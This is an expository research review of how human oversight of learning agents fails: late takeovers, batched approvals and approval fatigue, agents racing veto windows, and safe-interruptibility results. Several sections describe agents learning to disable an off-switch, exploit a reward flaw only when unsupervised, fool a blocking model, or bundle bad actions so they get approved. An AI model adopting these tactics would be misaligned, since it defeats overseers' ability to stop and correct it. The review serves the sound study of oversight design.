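Overseers of cars and robots often correct them by taking the controls. HG-DAgger, a common method, records what the overseer does during these takeovers and trains the agent to copy it. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, argues that copying alone teaches an agent to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses the timing of takeovers. It treats the agent's last few actions before a takeover as bad and its earlier actions as good enough, since the overseer let them pass.

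Learning from corrections depends on the overseer reacting promptly. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) shows a simulated car that leaves its lane several images before the human steps in. The researchers handle the delay by revising the actions recorded before the takeover. For example, if the car was steering straight four steps before the takeover and the overseer then steered left by 0.8, training might replace the steering values in between with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Agents trained this way drove for longer before needing help.

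Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, study overseers who may be much later than this. They model the overseer as adding up the agent's recent errors and taking over when the total passes an *intervention threshold*, α:

c*(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c*(sₜ, aₜ) > α.

Here c* is the overseer's sense of how bad each action is, and w is the number of past steps the overseer considers. An attentive overseer has a lower threshold than a distracted one, but a single critical error can exceed either threshold immediately.

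For example, suppose a car drifts off course, with an error of 0.1 on the first step, 0.2 on the second, and so on. An overseer who takes over once the errors add up to more than 1 does so at the fifth step, when the error is 0.5. If the threshold is 3, the overseer waits until the eighth step, when the error is 0.8. The car then gets no demonstration of how to stop the drift at 0.5. The recovery may pass back through 0.5, but by then the car is already heading toward the middle of the road.

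Zhu and colleagues make the same point with the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the overseer steps in just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees, but it may not learn to stay on the path. An agent that is corrected late therefore learns to recover from large errors better than it learns to avoid small ones.

They also suggest that overseers intervene later as they come to trust a policy to correct minor mistakes. If so, a policy's early progress would make its remaining small errors harder to remove. Zhu and colleagues built this pattern into their experiments by raising the target threshold as the policy improved, so the results don't show how much trust delays people. They did notice that human overseers were sometimes late without being asked to be, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the agent would recover.

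### Learning a cost from late takeovers

The Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI) method estimates which actions before a takeover caused it. After each takeover, the overseer rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from 1 for stepping in after a minor mistake to 4 for being unable to prevent a crash.

Training then compares short stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover and another didn't, and the overseer was at least as tolerant during the first, then the first must contain more total error. The method learns a cost c for each action so that the probability of ranking stretch i as worse than stretch j is

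P(i worse than j) = e^Cᵢ / (e^Cᵢ + e^Cⱼ),

where Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the total learned costs of the two stretches. With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 0.88. Over many comparisons, actions that tend to precede takeovers get higher costs, while harmless actions that happened to be nearby get lower ones.

Many unrealistic costs would satisfy these comparisons, so the method also adds random noise to the overseer's actions and trains the cost to equal the size of the noise. Finally, it trains the policy to copy the overseer where there is a demonstration and to keep the learned cost low everywhere. This gives the policy some guidance about the steps before the takeover, which HG-DAgger ignores.

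Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human overseers in three simple driving simulations. A run failed if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Simulation | Result | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance traveled | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway | Failed runs | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Completed runs | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Failed runs | 36% | 30% | 24% |
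| Intersection | Completed runs | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection | Failed runs | 45% | 44% | 40% |

EIL did very badly on the highway, probably because it treated silence as approval when the overseer hadn't reacted yet. LfDI did best there, but it also had extra information from the overseers' ratings and from driving data recorded without an overseer. Its failure rate rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers replaced the ratings with the target thresholds, and to 50% when they removed the additional driving data. Both versions still beat the other methods.

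The driving tests compare ways of learning from late takeovers, not late takeovers with prompt ones. For that comparison, Zhu and colleagues used Humanoid, a simulated body with many joints. It is too hard for people to control, so a trained policy played the overseer. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with three levels of delay:

| Delay | Average reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
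| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Reward was 20% lower with high delay than with low delay, and the termination figure, which the paper gives without a unit, was three times as high. No condition had zero delay. The harm from late takeovers outweighed any robustness the policy gained from seeing more varied situations. On the high-delay data, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, which recovers a little over 60% of the difference between high and low delay. The percentage is rough because results varied considerably between runs.

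The Humanoid results show that delay hurt performance, but they don't directly confirm the explanation about small and large errors. An experimenter could test it by starting two agents, one trained on prompt takeovers and one on late takeovers, from the same small error and measuring how soon each corrects it.

### How much depends on the training method

Some methods seem to tolerate delay much better than others. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. A simulated overseer could intervene only by pressing an emergency stop. One method, RLIF, penalizes the agent for each stop and gives it no other information about the task. It succeeded 62% of the time without delay, between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 1% with a delay of 32 steps.

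The researchers' own method, RIFT, also penalizes the agent for straying from a starting policy trained on demonstrations. It succeeded about 99% of the time at every delay, up to 64 steps. The starting policy already contained useful information about landing, so training relied less on identifying exactly which action caused a stop. An agent without a good starting policy would probably lack this protection against delay.

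The best evidence from real overseers comes from cars in three Chinese cities. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 recordings of people taking over from a driving system to retrain the system. In 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, the original system succeeded 70.9% of the time, and a version trained to copy the drivers succeeded 75.3% of the time. So corrections that often come late can still be better than none.

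Ren and colleagues then created versions of each correction that started 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Some of these would have driven the car off the road, so a separate model chose among the shifted versions, the original recording and variations on the system's own plans. Training on its choices raised the success rate to 81.6%. In a related test, allowing shifts of up to 1.5 seconds gave only 75.9%. This suggests that some corrections were late by well over the driver's reaction time, although the larger range also gave the model more options.

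### From simulated driving to other agents

The numbers from these experiments probably don't apply to other kinds of agents, because small errors in driving can grow into crashes within seconds. The simulations also simplify driving. For example, other cars in Ren and colleagues' scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the tested car did.

The explanation about missing demonstrations should apply more generally, to any agent that learns mainly by copying rescues. If a developer steps in only after a coding agent has broken a program, the record shows how to repair the program but not how to avoid the design choice that broke it.

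Software has an advantage over driving because the developer can look through the log and point to the decision that caused the problem. A correction that arrives a day late can then teach the agent about that decision, whereas a driver who grabs the wheel doesn't identify the original mistake. This only helps if the developer takes the time to find the decision. If they just fix the program, the coding agent gets a correction that, like the driver's, doesn't identify the original mistake.

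HG-DAgger and LfDI train agents by imitation and don't reward them for finishing before a person can react, so Zhu and colleagues' results don't show whether agents learn to act sooner after being overridden. A policy that keeps making small errors after late rescues may have had too few examples of how to avoid them, rather than having learned to take advantage of a slow overseer.

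## Batched and frequent requests: what volume does to approval

Finding the decision that broke a program takes time, and an overseer with many requests waiting has little to spare. People often lump together different kinds of requests. An agent may send many single requests, each answered separately. It may bundle specific actions into one yes-or-no request, which is batching in the strict sense. Or it may ask for approval of a plan, which describes what it intends to do before it has settled on the exact actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as a single decision that replaces step-by-step prompts. The coding agent Devin works this way, with a second checkpoint for the finished code.

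An overseer reviewing a bundle can see every action but may not have time to read them all. A plan is usually short enough to read, but it may leave out the harmful action. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A plan with that wording would have looked harmless, but the agent tried to delete branches from the shared copy of the code, when the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

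Even a single request can cover several actions. Programmers can join several commands into one line, and Anthropic's automated reviewer judges them as one action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The number of requests an overseer sees therefore depends partly on how the agent writes its commands.

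### One minute for twenty actions

Suppose an overseer has 60 seconds and spots a bad action with probability

1 − e^(−t/20)

after looking at it for t seconds. The formula is invented, but it has a realistic feature: the first few seconds of attention help more than later ones. If one action in a group is bad and the overseer divides the minute equally, the chances are:

| Actions sharing the 60 seconds | Seconds for each | Chance of catching the bad one |
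|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 95% |
| 5 | 12 | 45% |
| 10 | 6 | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 14% |

To get back to 95% with 20 actions, the overseer would need 20 minutes.

The result is the same whether the 20 actions arrive as a bundle or as single requests within the same minute. A bundle can help, because the overseer sees all the actions at once and can skip the plainly routine ones. If 16 of the actions are obviously safe and the bad one is among the other four, spending 15 seconds on each of those four gives a 53% chance of catching it. When the overseer can't tell which actions are safe, skipping some lowers the chance of catching the bad one. An overseer who picks three actions at random and spends 20 seconds on each has only a 9% chance.

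Bundles are most dangerous when bad actions are rare. If five of the 20 actions in a bundle are bad, the overseer has a 53% chance of spotting at least one, compared with 95% if all 20 are bad.

### What a verdict on a bundle teaches

Bundling also affects what the agent learns. Suppose again that an approved action earns a reward of 1 and a refused one earns 0, and that the overseer refuses a whole bundle if they spot a bad action in it and approves it otherwise.

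| Average reward | Each action alone, 60 seconds each | Bundle of 20, 60 seconds in total |
|---|---|---|
| The bad action | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Each of the 19 good actions | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Training rewards the bad action along with the 19 good ones if the overseer misses it, and punishes the good ones too if the overseer catches it. Late corrections cause the same credit assignment problem, except that the good actions there come after the bad one instead of in the same bundle.

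Training can still identify the bad action by comparing many bundles with different contents. Bundles that contain it receive an average reward of 0.86 per action, and bundles without any bad action receive 1, a gap of only 0.14 compared with 0.95 when the overseer judges each action alone. If two actions always appear together, training cannot identify which one is bad, however many verdicts the overseer gives. An agent that always makes a backup just before deleting the wrong file would learn to avoid the backup as much as the deletion.

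Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyzed a related problem mathematically. They divide each training episode into equal segments, and the agent gets feedback only at the end of each one. They measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. With one yes-or-no verdict per segment, their upper limit on regret contains the factor

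e^(Lr/2),

where L is the number of actions in a segment and r is the largest reward or penalty that one action can carry. With r = 0.2, this factor is 1.6 for segments of 5 actions, 7.4 for 20 and about 22,000 for 100. They also proved that no learning method can avoid exponential growth of nearly this kind.

The difficulty arises because the model makes the chance of a "yes" verdict depend on the segment's total reward. In a long segment, that total can be so high or so low that the verdict is almost always the same, whatever any single action contributed.

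Du and colleagues found that longer segments hardly slow learning if the agent instead receives the segment's total reward as a number. An overseer who reports "two of these are wrong" may therefore teach an agent much more than an overseer who just refuses the batch. This assumes the count is accurate, but an overseer with three seconds per action can't count faults reliably.

### Measuring approval fatigue

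Real overseers may suffer from *approval fatigue*, a decline in scrutiny as they answer more requests, whereas this report has so far assumed that they stay equally alert. Anthropic reported the best-known figure, a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, along with a 39% rejection rate for plans. An earlier Anthropic post put approvals at 93%.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. If 97% of the requests were fine, a perfectly careful person would approve exactly that many, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Measuring how carefully users review requests requires knowing which ones they should have rejected.

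Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command couldn't run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well in long sessions.

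The automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the reviewer would have allowed. Having both check every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual or more confident that nothing could go wrong. Each session also contained only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster, and that could explain some of the decline.

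Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default, and it sells Claude Code partly on how long the agent can work without interruption. The 89% figure doesn't account for false alarms, although these seem to be rare. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

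People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the out-of-bounds ones. The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, because these participants answered only 18 plain-language requests, more than a third of them out of bounds, rather than having to spot one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

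To reduce the number of prompts, Yan also had another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. Their prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Most had chosen "ask", and when the agent asked about an overreach action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. The comparison is loose because people who chose "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it. Still, getting fewer requests didn't lead people to scrutinize them more closely.

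In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so agents waited longer for reviews that were probably less thorough.

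The reviewers may have been responding to better code. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and developers updated the agents during the study. Code that people approve also tends to need fewer comments, so the drop in comments is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. However, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general.

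Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. The share was higher among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). These are self-reports, and heavy users of agents may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

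Too many approval requests can lead users to give an agent full autonomy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts. For some of these users, the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

### Why asking about everything can be less safe

If scrutiny falls with volume, each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less useful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off. A guard program gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

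r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
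| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is already tired when many of the dangerous ones arrive.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says the result follows from it. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, sending every action for review would be safest. The formula counts reviews but not rest, so it treats 100 requests in an hour as no more tiring than 100 over a week. The high percentages of missed dangers reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions, about two-thirds of which Turan labeled as needing approval or blocking.

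Anthropic's testers also got worse as requests accumulated, but they started from a much lower level. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, less than the 20% that Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. If real reviewers start out that inattentive, sending them fewer requests will help only if they examine each one more closely, which Yan's participants did not do.

Choosing when to ask can also save users time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared confirming an agent's work only at the end with confirming it at intermediate points that a model chose to minimize expected total time. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. An error caught midway leaves less work to redo. The study measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether people overlook fewer dangerous actions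 this way.

Fatigue could also mislead systems that learn when to ask. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. They mention Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input. Turan suggests, as future work, adjusting the guard according to what reviewers always approve. If a tired reviewer says yes to everything, such a system could learn to stop asking. This is a conjecture about a plausible design, and neither paper tests it.

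### One operator and many vehicles

Researchers on drones and other uncrewed vehicles have been studying how one person oversees many machines for much longer. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that estimates of how many drones one person can control must include the time the drones spend waiting for that person. These waits could cause the whole system to fail. A drone that needs a new route keeps flying while its operator deals with another one, whereas a coding agent can usually stop and wait.

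The experiment closest to frequent approval requests is in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010). One operator supervised several simulated vehicles while an automated planner proposed new schedules at one of three rates. Operators could accept a plan, reject it or try to change it, and could also request new plans themselves (Clare, 2010, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*). Rapid replanning increased operators' workload and worsened mission performance.

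Operators created some of that workload themselves. Those who followed the planner's prompts performed better than those who ignored them and replanned more often on their own initiative. Performance was measured by mission success, not by whether operators caught bad plans, so going along with the planner could look like skill. About 35% of participants were frustrated with the planner, and some complained that its plans didn't reflect their priorities.

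One person can direct far more vehicles by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on a field exercise at a US Army training site in which a single commander directed a swarm of ground robots and drones. An algorithm that estimated the commander's workload, mostly from recorded measurements, classified it as overload in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. The commander launched prepared mission plans or gave orders such as "surveil this building", and the robots worked out the rest. Giving such orders resembles approving a plan, so the exercise shows that a trained person can direct 100 robots, but not that anyone could judge 100 separate requests to fire.

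Sudden changes in volume may also matter. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms and asked for the color of a drone that had disappeared. Changes of two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. People did worse when the swarm grew by eight or more drones than when its size stayed the same, and better when it shrank by that much. An overseer who suddenly gets three times as many requests may have similar trouble, although approving an action is a different task from spotting a missing drone.

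### Do agents learn to bundle?

An agent that can choose how to group its requests doesn't always benefit from bundling them. In the earlier example of 20 actions, one of them bad, suppose the overseer spends 60 seconds on each request, whatever its size. The overseer approves an average of 19.05 actions if the agent sends them separately, but only 17.2 if it bundles them, because refusing the bundle also blocks the 19 good actions. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each approved action would do better to send them separately.

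A penalty for waiting can reverse this. If the agent receives a fixed penalty for each request, bundling avoids 19 penalties and becomes worthwhile once the penalty is above about 0.1. Slow approval could then teach an agent to bundle just to avoid waiting, with bad actions being approved as a side effect. The incentive to bundle is much stronger if the agent's reward depends on the bad action going ahead, because bundling raises that action's chance of approval from 5% to 86%.

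None of the experiments above gave a learning agent this choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a closer, theoretical example. After each episode, its learning algorithm decides how to divide the agent's actions into segments, and each segment gets a yes-or-no verdict. But the algorithm uses the verdicts to estimate the true reward and gains nothing from a "yes" itself. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Chatterji and colleagues, whose agent maximizes its chance of a positive verdict. That agent gets one verdict on the whole episode, so it cannot choose how to group its actions.

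An experiment could reward an agent for approvals and let it group its own requests. If bundles grew when answers were slower, the agent would have learned to save waiting time. To find out whether it had also learned to hide bad actions, the experimenters would have to remove any penalty for waiting and check whether bad actions ended up in larger bundles than safe ones.

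## Whether agents learn to act before a human can stop them

An agent that bundles its requests still has to wait for an answer, but under a veto arrangement an agent can act unless the overseer stops it. It may therefore gain by leaving the overseer less time to intervene. That would be preemptive action, which is easy to confuse with ordinary speed.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and an employee can cancel each payment until it clears. The agent can use an ordinary transfer or an instant one that costs a fee. It may favor instant transfers only because its training discounts delayed rewards. The choice is preemptive only if the agent learned it because the employee cancels fewer instant payments. To test this, an experimenter could train a second copy of the agent under an employee who never cancels anything. If that copy chooses instant transfers just as often, the first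 agent's choice was not preemptive.

The employee loses the same few seconds in both cases. But removing the discounting would slow down the merely impatient agent and not the preemptive one.

### A race against a ten-second overseer

Say the employee wants to cancel 30% of the payments and takes 10 seconds on average to do it. If reaction times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that the employee still hasn't reacted after w seconds is e^(−w/10). A payment with a veto window of w seconds then goes through with probability

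1 − 0.3 × (1 − e^(−w/10)).

Ordinary transfers have a 20-second window and succeed 74% of the time, while instant transfers have a 5-second window and succeed 88% of the time. If the agent earns 1 for each completed payment and 0 for each canceled one, it should choose the instant transfer even if the fee takes up to about 16% off the reward, because 0.74/0.88 is about 0.84.

All the extra successes are payments that the employee wanted to cancel. About 4 in 100 ordinary transfers go through unwanted, compared with about 18 in 100 instant transfers. The agent gains from these payments only because the reward counts them as successes. If unwanted payments earned nothing even when the employee was too late to cancel them, both kinds of transfer would be worth 0.70 before the fee, and the agent would have no reason to pay it.

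It seems natural that a slower overseer would always strengthen the incentive to hurry, but the formula gives a different pattern:

| Employee's average reaction time | Ordinary transfers that succeed | Instant transfers that succeed | Largest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 70% | 72% | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 74% | 88% | 16% |
| 60 seconds | 91% | 98% | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

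Whether or not the agent hurries, an employee who reacts in 2 seconds catches most unwanted payments, and one who needs ten minutes catches almost none. Hurrying makes the most difference when the overseer's reaction time is similar to the length of the windows. The ten-minute employee is still a bad overseer, since about 97% of the unwanted payments go through even when the agent doesn't hurry.

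Discounting can produce nearly the same behavior. Suppose the reward arrives when the window closes and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. An agent with no overseer would then accept a fee of up to 14% to get its reward 15 seconds sooner. Seeing an agent pay a 10% fee for instant transfers therefore wouldn't be enough to tell which explanation was right.

These numbers describe what earns the most reward. Whether training leads an agent there depends on the learning algorithm.

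### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), the best-known theoretical paper on this question, describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it receives nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

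Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior instead of an event in the world. The agent normally follows its learned policy π. When a human interrupts, it switches to a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still. Its actual behavior is a mixture:

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × π,

where I is the chance that the situation triggers an interruption and θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect. The theory needs θ to start below 1 and rise toward it, because an agent that people always stop in the same place may never learn what lies beyond. This is an awkward requirement for a real stop button, which ought to work every time from the first day.

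An agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it eventually learns is the best one for a world with no further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong compared two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each state, and after every step they move that estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)
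- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the action that actually came next)

When a human shuts down the warehouse robot after it steps outside, Q-learning still values that step by the best action the robot could have taken there, carrying in a box, so it keeps learning that going outside is worthwhile. Sarsa values the step by the shutdown that followed, so it learns to avoid going out in the rain.

The proof that Sarsa fails uses an even smaller example with a discount factor of 0.5. A safe option earns 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. A better option earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but it passes through a state where interruptions happen. If the interruptions take effect at least half the time, the better option is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa settles on the safe one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning doesn't have this problem, as long as the agent keeps trying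 every action in every state. A small change also fixes Sarsa. Its target should use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

The result also holds for an idealized agent that learns to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. Nobody can build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must come to resist shutdown.

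Two cases remained open. In the first, the agent can foresee interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. In the second, the agent is trained by policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Common training methods for language-model agents are forms of policy search.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents learn at once. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for passing. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses a little for following too closely. A person in the front car sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but doesn't dare to brake when the rear car is very close. The rear car therefore earns more by tailgating.

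Adam's brake works and nobody has tampered with it, but he can no longer use it safely. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because the rear car learns from interruptions of the front one. They proved that the problem goes away if the agents can detect interruptions and exclude the affected observations from their learning. This thought experiment illustrates how an agent could make a veto useless without touching the controls.

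### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this question in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent moves around a small grid toward a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The route to the goal passes through a corridor with an interruption square. Half the time, entering that square leaves the agent stuck there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but the agent has to take a detour to reach it.

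An agent that maximizes reward should press the button. The researchers wanted an agent that would neither seek nor avoid interruptions, so their safety score counts only episodes without an interruption. They trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each, from 20 random starting points, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, did not.

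Rainbow's good result depended on the training data recording the move the interruption imposed, "up", instead of the move the agent chose, "left". Leike and colleagues had to change their code to do this.

Pressing the button comes close to preemptive action, since the agent does it early so that a later stop has no effect. But the overseer's decision is a random draw made as soon as the agent enters the square, so the experiment has no approval latency or reaction time to vary.

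In a second test from the same collection, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal if a supervisor is present and none if the supervisor is away, and it can see which is the case. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Q-learning's indifference to being overridden didn't help, because this supervisor punishes the agent instead of replacing its action. With either algorithm, an overseer who reprimands an agent after it acts may therefore teach it to recognize when a reprimand is unlikely.

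### Two ways to get around an override

Leike and colleagues attributed the different results to whether the learning method was on-policy or off-policy. An *on-policy* method such as Sarsa learns the value of the behavior the agent is following, whereas an *off-policy* method such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another. This explanation fits A2C and Rainbow, but Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the distinction doesn't determine which result occurs.

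They introduced the *modified-action decision process*, which adds one ingredient to an ordinary decision process:

P(a | π, s) = the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π.

Without an overseer, this is the probability that the policy assigns to the action. With an overseer, the agent may choose "pay" and the rule may change that to "cancel". The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it continue.

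Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. An algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favors policies that steer toward situations with less oversight, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. Choosing an instant transfer fits this description because it leads to a situation where the employee has less time. An algorithm has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favors behavior that gets past the overseer in the current step, for example by looking acceptable. They note that the agent in Saunders and colleagues' experiment learned to produce inputs that fooled the model blocking its catastrophic actions.

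The four algorithms they analyzed differ in both respects:

| Algorithm | Steers toward less oversight | Adapts its current action to get past oversight | Heads for the off-switch button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Empirical Sarsa, like ordinary Sarsa, updates using the next action actually taken, while Virtual Sarsa uses one drawn from the agent's own policy, a fix Orseau and Armstrong proposed. Both are on-policy, but only Empirical Sarsa learns to press the button.

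Whether an agent learns to act before a human can stop it depends on the equation its algorithm solves. The equations for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave out the overseer's rule, so their solution is the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. Empirical Sarsa's equation includes the rule for future steps but not for the present one. Its agent therefore plans for later oversight but ignores oversight of its current action. This equation doesn't always have a solution. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and keep those that earn the most total reward, which accounts for everything that affects reward, including the overseer.

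Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which a supervisor runs a simulation of the agent before trusting it. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent picks the real task, the supervisor first simulates the agent. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, and it loses 3 points.

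Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm learned the same policy every time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw, and kept getting stopped, for an average reward near −3. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody would interfere, and exploited the flaw there for a reward near 1. Evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest rewards arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

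However, algorithms that are indifferent to overrides can also fail to avoid damage to themselves. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for a small bonus, after which random moves replace most of the moves it chooses. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the two algorithms that had headed for the off-switch button avoided it. In both tests, something other than the agent's policy decides what the agent does, and these algorithms can't distinguish an overseer's override from damage to the agent itself.

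### Which action the log records

A designer can partly control whether an agent learns to act before a human can stop it by choosing what the training data contain. In the payment example, suppose the fee for an instant transfer is 10%. While an ordinary payment is pending, the agent's intended action is to let it clear, and the employee may replace that action with a cancellation.

If the log records the *executed* action, Q-learning estimates two separate values for a pending payment, 1 for letting it clear and 0 for canceling it. The ordinary transfer gets the higher value, 1, and the instant transfer gets 0.90. The agent therefore chooses the ordinary transfer, which leaves the employee 20 seconds to stop the payment.

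If the log records the *intended* action, it counts every pending payment as "let it clear", including those the employee canceled. The estimate settles at 0.74. The instant transfer is worth 0.88 × 0.90, or about 0.79, so the agent now pays the fee and leaves the employee 5 seconds, even though the algorithm, the employee and the payments haven't changed.

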